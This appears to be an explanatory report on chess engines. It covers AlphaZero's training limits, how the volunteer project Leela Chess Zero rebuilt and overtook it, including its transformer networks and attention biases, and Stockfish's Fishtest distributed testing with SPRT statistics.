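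AlphaGo Zero's higher rating after its longer run does not show the effect of extra training alone, because DeepMind also doubled the depth of the network for that run, from 20 blocks of layers to 40.

DeepMind did train AlphaZero for longer in Go. In the 2018 announcement, Silver and colleagues reported 13 days of training, about nine times as long as in the preprint. They still plotted it over 700,000 steps, so the extra time probably went into playing more games for each step. The time for chess stayed at nine hours, although DeepMind had trained a new version for the 2018 matches. DeepMind's researchers may have expected little from a longer run in chess, or they may have seen no need for one, since the program was already beating Stockfish.

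### Longer runs with the same kind of network

DeepMind later trained AlphaZero for longer while studying other questions. The best evidence comes from *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah, Lai and colleagues, 2023), which compared a modified AlphaZero with an ordinary one. For the comparison, the team retrained the ordinary version with almost all the original settings for 1.6 million steps of 4,096 positions, which took about a week. This was 2.3 times as many steps as in 2017, but the new program only matched the published one's win rate against Stockfish 8.

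This is an imperfect test of longer training. Zahavy and colleagues don't give the win rate itself, and Stockfish 8 may have drawn too many games for a small improvement to show. They also hid the preceding moves from the network in some training positions so that it could later solve puzzles that come without a game history, which may have weakened it slightly. Still, if AlphaZero had been improving quickly when DeepMind stopped training it in 2017, more than twice as many steps should have made a visible difference.

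In the same work, Zahavy and colleagues found a weakness that more training of the same kind would probably not have fixed. They collected 53 positions designed to confuse engines. Many were fortresses, in which the side with far fewer pieces can hold a draw because the opponent cannot break through. They called this the Penrose set, after the physicist Roger Penrose, who made this type of position famous. AlphaZero solved under 4% of the positions, even with a million searches per position. When the researchers started some of its self-play games from these positions, without giving it the solutions, it learned to solve 96%. On a second set of 15 difficult puzzles, the same change raised its score from 12% to 76%.

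This was only partly memorisation. When AlphaZero practised on a random part of the Penrose set, it solved 88% of the rest. When it practised on one Penrose position and faced a different one, it solved only 12%.

These experiments used a smaller and faster training setup than the week-long run. They suggest that AlphaZero could learn such positions but almost never encountered them, because two copies of the same program tend to play similar games. Playing 100 million more games in the same way would add few such positions. But fortresses are rare in real games, so fixing this weakness might have gained AlphaZero few Elo points.

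### A network borrowed from Go

A network with a fixed number of parameters can store a limited amount of chess knowledge, however long it trains. AlphaZero's network was small by later standards. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes it as 20 blocks, each with two layers of 256 filters. A filter detects a pattern across a square and its immediate neighbours. Each layer has 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 parameters, about 590,000, so the 40 layers have about 24 million.

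The layout came from Go, and Silver and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that chess was "arguably" less suited to it. In Go, a local pattern means much the same anywhere on the board and what matters most is often close by, whereas a chess queen can check a king from the opposite corner. Because a filter covers only one square in each direction, information about that queen has to pass through about seven layers to reach the king's square. AlphaZero had enough layers for this, but it had to use some of them to move information across the board.

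DeepMind could have used a larger network, but it would have taken longer to evaluate each position, so the search would have covered fewer positions in a given time and self-play games would have taken longer to produce. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) examines this trade-off by training AlphaZero-style programs of many sizes on two simpler board games, Connect Four and Pentago. The best network size grew steadily with the amount of training compute. If the same holds for chess, 20 blocks could have been a reasonable choice for five chip-years but too small for five hundred.

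Training length and network size are hard to separate. A hundred times more training would probably have helped AlphaZero most if DeepMind had also enlarged the network, as it did for AlphaGo Zero. One poster on the Lichess forum put the difference between the best 30-block and the best 20-block networks at about 100 Elo points. The poster gave no test conditions, so this is a rough figure, but it is larger than any gain DeepMind has reported from longer training in chess.

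DeepMind also left other settings largely unexplored. In December 2018, a forum member asked why AlphaZero used 800 searches per move in its training games. With 400, it could have played about twice as many games on the same chips, and with 1,600 it would have played half as many games but at a higher standard. Albert Silver, another participant in *Alphazero news*, recalled that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said in a live talk that nobody was certain 800 was the best choice. Silver found this odd, because DeepMind could generate 44 million games in a few hours and so could easily have tried another number.

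### Why DeepMind stopped

DeepMind did not optimise AlphaZero for chess because it wanted to show that one algorithm could master several games without special adjustment. In the Chess.com article *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, David Silver, who led the project, said that you could take the algorithm "and not twiddle anything, it just works". Silver and colleagues wrote in the preprint that some techniques from ordinary chess engines would probably improve AlphaZero, but they deliberately left these out and suggested them for future research.

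DeepMind kept working on the program for a while. In December 2018, when a forum member asked whether AlphaZero would beat the latest Stockfish, Lai declined to speculate but said in *Alphazero news* that "AlphaZero today is not the same as AlphaZero in the paper". DeepMind never published a match showing how strong this later version was.

Outsiders could not continue AlphaZero's training because DeepMind never released the program or its trained network. When a forum member asked for both, Lai answered that AlphaZero was closely tied to Google's internal systems, so a release would mean a lot of work for little scientific value. He thought the ideas mattered more than DeepMind's implementation, and hoped Leela would soon reach AlphaZero's level.

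DeepMind published enough to help people rebuild AlphaZero. In their announcement *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018), the Leela developers welcomed the released games, the outline of the training code and details that the preprint had left out. They compared these with their own program and found several differences. For example, AlphaZero added randomness to its choice of moves only in the first 15 moves of each training game.

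But a description of the method is much less useful than the trained network. With the network, outsiders could have tested AlphaZero against new engines or continued its training, but with only the description they first had to repeat the five chip-years of self-play. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, complained that this kept outsiders from reproducing DeepMind's own research on AlphaZero, and used a family of Leela networks with the same design instead.

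### What DeepMind did next

DeepMind announced its next major game-playing program, MuZero, in 2019. AlphaZero had the rules of chess built in and used them to work out which position each move would lead to. MuZero received no such rules for its search. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves and searched through those predictions, which let the same method play Atari video games in addition to chess, shogi and Go. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess despite having to learn more for itself, but it wasn't a stronger engine.

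DeepMind also used AlphaZero to try out new versions of chess. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik proposed small rule changes, such as removing castling, and AlphaZero learned each variant by self-play. This quickly showed how strong players might come to play a game that nobody had yet studied. AlphaZero's ability to learn a game in hours mattered much more here than its exact strength.

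To study what AlphaZero had learned about chess, McGrath and colleagues, including Kramnik, recorded the activity in each layer of its network on positions from 100,000 human games. They then tested whether a simple formula could calculate familiar concepts from this activity, such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. This worked for many concepts, and many of them appeared at about the same early point in training. Early on, AlphaZero's evaluation depended mainly on the value of the pieces, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

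McGrath and colleagues trained their AlphaZero for a million steps, a number they call arbitrary and slightly above the original. They wanted to know what the network learned and when, so they didn't test whether the extra steps made it stronger.

Zahavy and colleagues' 2023 project was the only one of these to report a gain in strength over AlphaZero. They trained a single network to play as ten different players, rewarding nine for reaching different kinds of positions from the others, while the tenth played only to win. They hoped a team of varied players might solve puzzles that a single program could not.

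The strongest player scored 54.25% against ordinary AlphaZero, a lead of about 30 Elo. The main reported gain of 50 Elo came from choosing a suitable player for each opening. Zahavy and colleagues played every opening 500 times and chose the player for each game from the results of the other 499 runs. In a real tournament, an engine would not have such results against its opponent.

The games were also very fast, with 400 searches, or about a tenth of a second, per move. They started from 74 openings that the grandmaster Matthew Sadler chose to give one side a big advantage, sometimes as much as 15 pawns by an engine's evaluation. Engines also tend to gain more against closely related engines than against unrelated ones, as Lai argued in 2018. The 50 points therefore can't be added to AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish.

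In 2024, DeepMind researchers tested how well a neural network could play chess without search. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on positions that Stockfish had evaluated. The largest had 270 million parameters, more than ten times as many as AlphaZero, and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. This is grandmaster level, though well below an engine that searches.

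Other teams applied AlphaZero's method outside games, to find faster ways of multiplying matrices and to compress video. Their work doesn't show how strong AlphaZero could have become at chess.

Training time alone therefore explains little of why other engines overtook AlphaZero. Doubling the number of steps made no reported difference, and nobody has published the result of a run a hundred times as long, with or without a larger network. Each run took nine hours, so DeepMind could have tried many improvements, but it had already shown what it wanted to show about chess. When Zahavy and colleagues tested their retrained program against an outside opponent in 2023, they again used Stockfish 8, which was more than six years old.

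## How did Leela Chess Zero rebuild AlphaZero and pass it?

Leela Chess Zero probably reached AlphaZero's strength around the start of 2019, about a year after the project began. Its volunteers spent much of 2018 fixing bugs and guessing at settings that DeepMind had left out of the preprint. They then departed from AlphaZero by making the network larger, training it on stored games and, from 2022, replacing AlphaZero's type of network with a transformer. In 2024, DeepMind researchers entered a recent Leela and a retrained AlphaZero in the same tournament, and Leela's rating was almost 400 Elo points higher.

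### A public version

Linscott presented the project in *Announcing lczero* on 9 January 2018. The post said it was exciting that such a different way of playing could compete with ordinary engines, and that "we need a public version of this". The forum was still arguing about AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, but Linscott did not present the project as a test of DeepMind's result. Daniel Shawul, who had written the engine Scorpio, joked in the thread that everyone who complained about the match now had an obligation to contribute computing power.

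The first network had five blocks of 64 filters, or about 370,000 parameters. AlphaZero's had 20 blocks of 256 filters and 64 times as many parameters. Even with so small a network, Linscott's laptop could evaluate only 1,200 positions per second, or 120 on its own graphics chip. A desktop with a Titan X graphics card could evaluate about 2,000.

Linscott ran the first training cycle overnight on just 160 self-play games, then played the new network against the random one it had started from. The new network won 31 games, drew 66 and lost 3. That score of 64 out of 100 is a lead of 100 Elo, the same as AlphaZero's over Stockfish in 2017. But both of Linscott's networks were hopeless at chess, so the gain showed only that the program could learn and, as Linscott put it, that the code was "not too buggy".

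In one early training game, White marched its king up the board and Black checkmated it with a pawn on move 8. When a reader asked how White could miss a mate in one, Linscott explained that the search looked at only 800 positions per move and might never try the mating move if the network gave it a low probability. The search also still used the exploration constant from Leela Zero, the Go program. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, Leela Zero's author, had seen similar mistakes in Go, where one player would pass without noticing that the other could then win immediately by passing too. He expected the network to learn to avoid such mistakes.

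The next, more serious problem was that the network became so good at drawing that soon nearly all the training games were draws. If nine games in ten end in a draw, a network that predicts a draw in every position has an average error of only 0.1 in the first term of the loss, so training does little to teach it which side stands better. Linscott considered building each training set from equal numbers of wins, losses and draws, but first trained a network on games that Stockfish had played against itself.

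This is supervised training, in which a network learns from a fixed set of positions already labeled with target values. One forum member objected that it was like cheating, since the "zero" in the name stands for starting without chess knowledge, but Linscott only wanted to expose bugs in the search. The resulting network lost all three games that Shawul played against it with a version of Scorpio. Linscott thought this was partly because Stockfish's games record only the move played, while self-play also records how the search divided its visits among the alternatives. By 30 January the supervised network was winning attacking games against GNU Chess, an old free engine. Linscott (2018) announced in *LCZero is learning* that self-play from scratch would come next.

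### Replacing 5,000 chips

Volunteers play Leela's training games by running a program called the client, which contains the engine, sends finished games to the project's server and downloads new networks from it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* page, a team around Alexander Lyashuk soon rewrote the engine to make it faster, and the new version was named Lc0.

Lyashuk's team had far less computing power than DeepMind, so it made sense to start with small, fast networks. These improve sooner but also stop improving sooner, and then the project has to move to a larger one. The wiki lists four sizes from the early years. The parameter counts follow from the number of filters and blocks, ignoring the small output layers:

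| Filters | Blocks | Parameters, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 0.4 million |
| 128 | 10 | 3 million |
| 192 | 15 | 10 million |
| 256 | 20 | 24 million (AlphaZero's size) |

By mid-2025 volunteers had contributed more than 2.5 billion games, over 50 times the 44 million that AlphaZero played. At their rate of around a million games a day, they would need about six weeks to match AlphaZero's total. However, the games come from many separate training runs, and no single network learned from all of them.

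### Bugs, restarts and missing settings

While preparing version 0.17 in 2018, the Leela Chess Zero developers found that they had stored the counter for the fifty-move rule in the wrong place in the training data. The rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Every network until then had trained without the counter, so none could tell a winning position with plenty of moves left from the same position one move away from a draw. A mistake like this can go unnoticed for months because the network still improves, only less than it should. The developers said they had already had numerous problems with the way they encoded positions.

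The preprint caused another difficulty by not giving the value of the exploration constant, c in the formula for U. The team had to find a good value by trial, and each trial meant a long training run. They judged the value in the run called Test10 too low and raised it to 5.0 for Test20, but this never really worked, and they suspended the run on 16 November 2018. The Leela Chess Zero developers described its successor, Test30, as "test10 without the bugs". It kept 5.0 but added a correction called policy sharpening. A high constant spreads the search's visits over many moves, including bad ones. Because the policy learns to imitate the visits, it also spreads its probability over too many moves, and sharpening counteracts this.

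The Science paper supplied the missing details three weeks after the Leela Chess Zero developers stopped Test20. They could then compare their settings with DeepMind's.

The exploration constant mattered most. AlphaZero's search counted a loss as 0 and a win as 1, while Leela's counted them as −1 and +1, so the same constant has half the effect in Leela. AlphaZero's starting value of 1.25 corresponds to 2.5 in Leela, but Test20 and Test30 had used twice that.

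It also turned out not to be a constant. In the Science paper it grows with the number of visits M to the position:

c = 1.25 + log((M + 19,653) / 19,652)

After the 800 visits of a training search, the second term is only 0.04. After a million visits it is 3.9, and c has quadrupled. This growth hardly affects training, but it matters in a tournament game, where the search runs for minutes. The Leela developers had already noticed that after a very long search their engine tended to settle on one move and never switch. As c grows, the search keeps returning to moves it has neglected.

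AlphaZero and Leela also scored untried moves differently. The formula Q + U needs a move's average value, which an untried move doesn't have. Leela assumed that an untried move was about as good as the position it came from. AlphaZero counted it as a loss, so its search tried a new move only if the policy's probability was high enough to outweigh that.

The Leela developers, following the preprint, had allowed random moves throughout their training games, whereas AlphaZero allowed them only at the start. When both sides can blunder at random in the endgame, one of them will sometimes win a position that should be a draw, and a network trained on these results will overrate such positions. The developers hoped that limiting random moves to the start of the game would stop Leela from waiting for its opponent to blunder.

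DeepMind had also trained on positions from the last million games, while Leela used the last 500,000, and had produced new networks a quarter as often as Leela did. The Leela team released a new version within days so that people could try AlphaZero's settings, but expected little immediate benefit because most of the settings would help only after new networks were trained. The team gave no estimate of how much each change would help.

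### From last place to the title

Leela entered TCEC in April 2018, in the lowest division of season 12, and finished last. It lost 25 of its 28 games, drew two, and won one only because its opponent, Scorpio, crashed after three moves. Four months later it won the same division with 14 wins, 12 draws and 2 losses. It went from about 450 Elo points below the other engines in the division to about 160 above them, though the gain of 600 points is only a rough figure because some of the opponents were different.

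Leela improved unevenly. In July 2018 it came seventh out of eight at the World Computer Chess Championship in Stockholm. After winning TCEC's fourth division in August, it came third in the division above. But in season 14, which began in November, it won the third, second and first divisions in turn. In the top division it got the draw it needed with Black against Stockfish in the last round to finish ahead of Komodo. It then lost the superfinal to Stockfish by one point.

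Leela won the title the next season and again in season 17. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the results of the three superfinals, from which the Elo figures follow. The margins of error assume independent games, as before:

| Season | Superfinal ended | Leela won–drew–lost against Stockfish | Leela's score | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | 9–81–10 | 49.5 | −3 ± 30 |
| 15 | May 2019 | 14–79–7 | 53.5 | 24 ± 31 |
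| 17 | April 2020 | 17–71–12 | 52.5 | 17 ± 37 |

No single one of these matches shows that either engine was stronger. Across all of them, Leela scored 155.5 points out of 300, a lead of about 13 Elo points with a margin of error of 19. Leela and Stockfish were about equally strong in these years, and luck played a large part in who won the title. In season 17, Leela won six of the last ten games.

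Leela did seem to evaluate some positions correctly earlier than Stockfish did. In game 61 of the season 15 superfinal, it played Black in the Trompowsky Attack opening. Its evaluation jumped in one move from about level to more than a pawn in its own favour. Stockfish's evaluation didn't show Black ahead at all until 15 moves later. Leela won both games of the pair, the second as White from the same opening.

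In season 16, between the two titles, Leela missed the superfinal because it didn't beat weaker engines often enough. It was the only engine in the top division that didn't lose a game, and it beat Stockfish once in six games. But it won only nine games in total and finished third, behind Stockfish and AllieStein, which won 14 each.

AllieStein was an offshoot of the project. It combined Allie, an engine that could run Leela's networks with its own search, with Stein, a network trained by supervised learning on games between other engines. TCEC admitted the combination as a separate competitor. Because Leela's code and networks were public, others could replace one part and keep the rest, which nobody could do with AlphaZero.

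In April 2019 Leela also became the first neural-network engine to win Chess.com's championship, and it won four editions in a row in 2019 and 2020. Stockfish took the TCEC title back in the summer of 2020, and Leela has not won a superfinal since.

### Larger networks and stored games

With Test30 the project had networks of AlphaZero's size and design, and the developers then kept enlarging them. By December 2021 their strongest network of this type, T78, had 195 million parameters, about seven times as many as AlphaZero. They had also improved the blocks with a technique called squeeze-and-excitation, in which each block averages the output of every filter over the whole board and uses the averages to strengthen some filters and weaken others. The strength of a filter that covers only neighbouring squares can then depend on the rest of the board.

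Leela's networks also gained extra outputs. According to *On the Road to Perfection* (2021), a study of how well Leela plays endgames, one predicts how many moves the game has left. Another splits the value into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. With a single number, a dead draw and a wild position that either side may win both score 0, though they call for very different play.

A more radical change was in how the networks learned. The same study describes T networks, which learn by self-play as AlphaZero did, and J networks, which learn by supervised training on games that T networks have already played. The J networks were stronger, and the team used them in tournaments. The version that won season 17 was labeled "sv-t60-3010", which apparently marks it as a supervised network trained on games from the T60 run.

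A network can become stronger than the one whose games it trains on because the stored games record the results of the older network's search, which are better than its own first assessments. Self-play works for the same reason.

The method also saves a great deal of computing, because playing the games takes far more computing than training on them, and developers can reuse the same games to train and compare many network designs. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) used 500 million games from a single year of Leela's self-play, with about 200 positions in each. Its largest network trained on 15 billion positions, five times as many as AlphaZero, using eight graphics cards. The collection held about 100 billion positions, so the network did not need to train on most of them or memorise any.

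In early experiments, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) found that the type of network that had played the stored games made almost no difference, but the player's strength when using search did matter. The data still came from self-play by programs that had started from the rules alone, so Leela still followed AlphaZero in this respect.

### One token per square

AlphaZero's network was convolutional, as was Leela's until 2022. Convolutional filters each cover only neighbouring squares, so information crosses the board slowly. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024), the older networks therefore tended to miss ideas that involve distant squares, such as several pieces lined up on the same file.

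A transformer doesn't have this limitation. It works on a list of items called tokens, and in Leela's version there are 64 tokens, one for each square. Each describes what stands on its square now and what stood there in the previous seven positions, along with general information such as castling rights. In every layer each token collects information from all the others through a calculation called attention. For square i, the network gives every square j a score:

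e_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + b_ij

Here q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the network computes from the contents of squares i and j, and their product is large when the lists match. The term b_ij is a bias that depends on where the squares are. The network turns the 64 scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Square i then receives a weighted average of the information from all the squares, so a bishop on a1 can affect h8 in one step.

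Without the bias, attention has no built-in information about position. Language models usually add it by giving less weight to words that are further apart. That would be wrong for chess, where a1 and h8 are as far apart as two squares can be but lie on the same diagonal. Whether a piece can move from one square to the other is more useful than the distance between them.

As a made-up example of what the bias does, suppose a rook on c1 attends to only three other squares: c5, which holds an enemy knight, g4, which holds the enemy queen, and c3, which is empty. If the squares' contents alone give scores of 1, 1 and 0, the weights are 42%, 42% and 16%. If the bias then adds 2 to each square on the rook's file, the scores become 3, 1 and 2, and the weights become 67%, 9% and 24%, so most of the rook's attention goes to the piece it can attack. Monroe and colleagues show a similar real case,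 in which the contents picked out the important pieces, the bias picked out the squares a rook's move away, and the two together picked out a pinned knight on c5.

The Leela team first let the network learn a fixed bias for each pair of squares. Each layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads, and each head got its own set of 64 × 64 biases. This made the network play as if it were 50% larger, with almost no loss of speed. But how closely two squares are connected also depends on the position, since pawns can block a bishop's diagonal. So the developers added a module called smolgen, which compresses the whole position into a list of 256 numbers and computes new biases from it for every head. Smolgen improved play about as much as making the network another 50% larger, and slowed it by only 10%. Jung (2026), in *Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur*, reposted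 a team announcement that gives smolgen's current name, Geometric Attention Bias.

Nobody told the network how the pieces move, but most of its attention heads specialise in the movements of one piece. Some find the enemy pieces that can move to a given square, though not perfectly. In one position, the Leela Chess Zero developers found a head that treated a knight on d4 as if it could go to f6, which is a bishop's move. They suspect that the head had detected that a knight and a bishop could reach f6 and, as a shortcut, attended to every enemy knight and bishop on a line or knight's jump from there, without checking which piece moves in which way.

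The first transformer, BT1, was about as strong as T78, and each of the next three was a clear improvement. In this table, operations are the billions of arithmetic steps needed to evaluate one position, and the last column gives the gain over T78 when both networks simply play the move their policy rates highest, with no search:

| Network | Date | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Gain without search (Elo) |
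|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 (convolutional) | December 2021 | 194.5 | 12.5 | – |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | 13 |
| BT2 (adds smolgen) | March 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | 123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 4.2 | 179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 7.6 | 270 |

BT4 has about as many parameters as T78 but needs only about 60% of the computation, so the engine can search more positions in the same time.

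Tournament engines search, however, which makes up for some of a weaker network's mistakes. Monroe and colleagues measured how much of the gain remained with search. They put a transformer with 191 million parameters and a convolutional network with 195 million, apparently T78, into the same Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three speeds. The two versions took turns on the same graphics card and played pairs of games from unbalanced openings. The transformer version led by 112, 111 and 105 Elo points, with a margin of error of 7. In the slowest match it won 779 games, drew 1,031 and lost 190.

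So the advantage with search was well under half the advantage without it. It was still large, and Monroe and colleagues point out that 14 months of work on Stockfish, from version 16 to 17, gained about 46 points in similar tests. But at the typical speed of their cards, each side had only 8 to 32 seconds for the whole game, plus a tiny increment per move, while TCEC's superfinals allow hours. The opponent was also another Leela, which probably exaggerates the gain. The transformers have beaten Stockfish too, in TCEC's knockout cup and two of its shorter events, though with earlier networks than the one in this test.

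Leela's transformers may also have improved where AlphaZero was especially weak. Zahavy and colleagues found that AlphaZero solved almost none of their fortress positions. In a 2024 game in Chess.com's championship, Leela built a fortress in a lost position against Stockfish. Stockfish continued to evaluate the position as better than +3, which normally means a certain win, for more than 100 moves, but the game was a draw. Monroe and Chalmers later gave one position from this game to their largest network. Without any search, it put the chance of a draw at 76% and gave the only drawing move a probability of 93%. They chose this single position because the network did well on it, and nobody has reported Leela's score on the full set from Zahavy and colleagues.

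### When did Leela pass AlphaZero?

Leela's Test30 networks, usually called T30, have AlphaZero's architecture, so they are the natural place to look for when Leela caught up. In the Chess.com blog post *Leela Chess Zero*, BugMeLater dates T30 to September 2018 and writes that it finally reached AlphaZero's strength, but gives no measurement.

Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) offers better evidence, comparing networks on 1,000 chess puzzles from the site Lichess. To rule out help from search, the testers had each network evaluate the position after every legal move and play the move that left the opponent worst off. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. The testers took AlphaZero's scores from a chart by DeepMind's researchers. AlphaZero and T30 did about equally well, and the later Leela networks did much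 better.

Hammersborg and Strümke found another similarity when they repeated DeepMind's study of what AlphaZero had learned, using T30 networks from 12 stages of training. They tested for nine concepts, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen, and the results looked strikingly similar to AlphaZero's. Together with the puzzle results, this suggests that the volunteers had rebuilt AlphaZero's network, not just made one with similar specifications, though networks that have learned the same concepts can still differ in strength.

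Neither test involved a game between the two programs. For actual play in 2019 and 2020, the only link between them is Stockfish. AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 by 52 points from the normal starting position and by about 31 from TCEC's openings. Leela was level with Stockfish in February 2019 and perhaps slightly ahead in April 2020, and by then Stockfish had become much stronger. One estimate that circulated among players put Stockfish 11, from January 2020, at 166 points above Stockfish 8. Adding up the numbers gives

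Leela over Stockfish 8: 17 + 166 = 183
Leela over AlphaZero: 183 − 52 = 131

This reasoning is too simple, because Stockfish's gains against its own older versions do not carry over fully to other opponents, and AlphaZero had done about as well against the Stockfish of January 2018 as against Stockfish 8. If none of the 166 points had counted against AlphaZero, it would still have been slightly ahead of Leela in 2020. It is very unlikely that none would have counted, but no result from those years shows how many would have. The hardware, openings and thinking times also differed. The evidence shows at most that Leela had probably caught up by early 2019, when it held its own against a Stockfish that was presumably about a year newer than any AlphaZero had faced.

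The AlphaZero of the 2017 and 2018 matches never played a modern engine, but a version that DeepMind retrained in 2020 did. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used it as an opponent for a DeepMind chess network trained to play without search. The retrained AlphaZero had 27.6 million parameters and had learned from 44 million games. Another opponent was Leela's T82, then the largest network on the project's website. AlphaZero and T82 each had 400 searches per move. The eleven players also included Stockfish 16 and versions of Leela and AlphaZero without search, and each pair played 400 games from standard openings.

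| How the program chose its move | AlphaZero's rating | Leela's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's favourite move | 1777 | 2292 | 515 |
| The best value one move ahead | 1992 | 2418 | 426 |
| A search of 400 positions | 2470 | 2858 | 388 |

A gap of 388 Elo points means an expected score of about 90% for the stronger player. On 10,000 puzzles, AlphaZero with search failed 4.4% and Leela failed 0.4%. Giving both programs the same number of searches would have favoured AlphaZero, because the slower program gets more time. In a separate timing test on one of Google's chips, AlphaZero needed 0.29 seconds for its 400 searches and Leela needed 0.12.

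This is by far the strongest evidence that Leela has passed AlphaZero, and it comes from researchers with no reason to favour Leela. It does not show how large the lead would be in a serious game. In the 2018 match AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second for minutes at a time, or more than 10 million per move, compared with only 400 per move here. The gap in the table shrinks as the programs search more positions, and draws would shrink it further because players who make fewer mistakes draw more often, so it could well be much smaller than 388 points at tournament speed. The ratings also come from all the games in the event, and Ruoss and colleagues do not give the score of the 400 games between Leela and AlphaZero.

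The tournament doesn't show which advantage gave Leela its lead either. Leela's T82 network was larger than AlphaZero's, had a better design and had learned from games by stronger players. Ruoss and colleagues call T82 a convolutional network with 768 filters and 15 blocks, but it was probably a transformer, because the BT2 and BT3 transformers have those dimensions.

Monroe and Chalmers come closer to isolating the quality of the network because they counted the computation. Their smallest transformer has only 6 million parameters and needs 214 million operations to evaluate a position, about an eighth of the 1.77 billion that AlphaZero's network needs. When each network simply played the move its policy ranked highest, the transformer was rated 2105 and AlphaZero 1620, and the transformer solved 65% of the puzzles against AlphaZero's 61%. The AlphaZero figures came from an early version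 of DeepMind's study. Ruoss and colleagues later raised AlphaZero's rating to 1777, which would cut the transformer's lead from 485 points to about 330.

Part of this lead came from better training games. The small transformer learned from 53 million games played by a Leela network of about 100 million parameters, which searched 600 positions per move, while AlphaZero learned only from its own games. Monroe and Chalmers tested the design separately by training three versions of the small network on the same games, each with a different encoding of the squares' positions. The version with the best encoding predicted the search's top move 59.3% of the time, and the one with the simplest did so 57.4% of the time. That difference of 1.9 percentage points is larger than the gain of about 1.5 points they got from doubling the network at this size.

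## How does Stockfish improve through volunteers' tests?

Stockfish's developers improve it through small changes. They accept a change only after the changed program has done well enough against the unchanged one over thousands of games, which volunteers' computers play through a testing system called Fishtest. By January 2020, before Stockfish used any neural network, these changes had made it about 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero, as measured in games against older versions of Stockfish.

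### Five ideas and one computer

Gary Linscott, who later started Leela, wrote Fishtest in 2013. In *Personal Projects*, he writes that engine programmers usually have five ideas and enough computing power to test one. Testing one small change properly takes thousands of games, which can occupy a home computer for days.

Linscott spread the games over other people's machines. The Chessprogramming wiki dates the first public trial to 5 March 2013. In the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing*, Linscott asked for volunteers with at least four spare processor cores. Soon up to six computers were running at once, and they had played more than 400,000 games.

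Marco Costalba, who maintained Stockfish at the time, called this the last of three steps. Glaurung's releases had been open source, Stockfish had then let anyone follow its development change by change, and now anyone could see and join the testing too. The developer of Houdini, a leading rival engine, replied in the same thread that massive testing was "a necessary evil", and that anyone could buy a couple of cheap servers and play 100,000 games a day, but somebody still had to come up with good ideas. Linscott agreed that ideas were the key, but added that a public system shows everybody which ideas have worked and which have failed.

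Stockfish's developers soon came to a similar view. When they released Stockfish 4 later in 2013, Fishtest had 41 machines with 136 cores, but they wrote that their real advantage was developing in public, however much hardware they had. Fourteen people had contributed to that version. Linscott points out that developers of commercial engines usually had to run tests on their own machines. Stockfish's code was already public, so its developers could send every experiment to strangers' computers.

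### From an idea to a merged change

Suppose a contributor thinks that Stockfish should value a pair of bishops more highly. The contributor copies the source code, raises that value and runs a built-in benchmark, which counts the positions the program searches in a fixed set of problems. Two copies that search in the same way produce the same count, so it works as a fingerprint. The contributor then publishes the changed code and submits it to Fishtest with a short description.

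Each volunteer's computer runs a program called the worker. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, the worker downloads the source code of the current and changed versions of Stockfish, compiles them for its own processor, plays a batch of games between them and sends the results to the central server. Both versions run on the same machine, so a slow computer handicaps them equally. The server also checks statistically for workers whose results differ suspiciously from everyone else's.

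In the short test, each side has 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move. A change that passes moves to a long test, with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The short games take about a sixth as long and eliminate most bad ideas. The long games show whether the change still helps when the engine searches deeper, as it does in a tournament.

If the change passes both tests, the contributor asks the maintainers to merge it into the official code, though they may still refuse. Stockfish's guide for contributors, *Creating my first test*, warns that a change which makes the program much more complicated has to bring a big benefit. Contributors must test each idea separately, and the guide asks them to avoid adding ten or more lines at once, which it calls a "hippopotamus". For simplifications, which remove code, contributors only have to show that the change does no noticeable harm.

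Fishtest can also look for better values of the numbers in the code. If a bonus stands at 20, for example, it can play a version with 24 against a version with 16 and move the bonus slightly towards the winner:

new value = old value + c · r · (wins − losses)

Here c is the step size, in this case 4, and r is a small rate. With r at 0.002 and three more wins than losses, the bonus rises from 20 to 20.024. Both c and r shrink as the games go on, so the value settles.

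### When to stop a test

Fishtest doesn't fix the number of games in advance. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, which stops as soon as the evidence for or against a change is strong enough. A change from August 2020 shows how this works. Stockfish had just gained NNUE, its small neural network, which ran more slowly than the hand-written evaluation on most computers. A contributor with the username MJZ1977 proposed using the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material. The results appear in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020):

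| Test | Games | Won–drew–lost | Score | Gain in Elo | Final LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3,168 | 560–2,208–400 | 52.5% | 17.6 | 2.95 |
| Long | 3,200 | 287–2,730–183 | 51.6% | 11.3 | 2.98 |

In the short test, 560 wins and 2,208 draws make 1,664 points out of 3,168, and the Elo formula gives

400 × log₁₀(0.5253 / 0.4747) ≈ 17.6

The last column is the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which determines when the test ends. The server compares two hypotheses, which in the short test were that the change was worth −0.5 Elo and that it was worth +1.5. It calculates how probable the results so far would be under each hypothesis, divides the probability for +1.5 by the probability for −0.5, and takes the natural logarithm. The LLR starts at zero and rises or falls as results come in.

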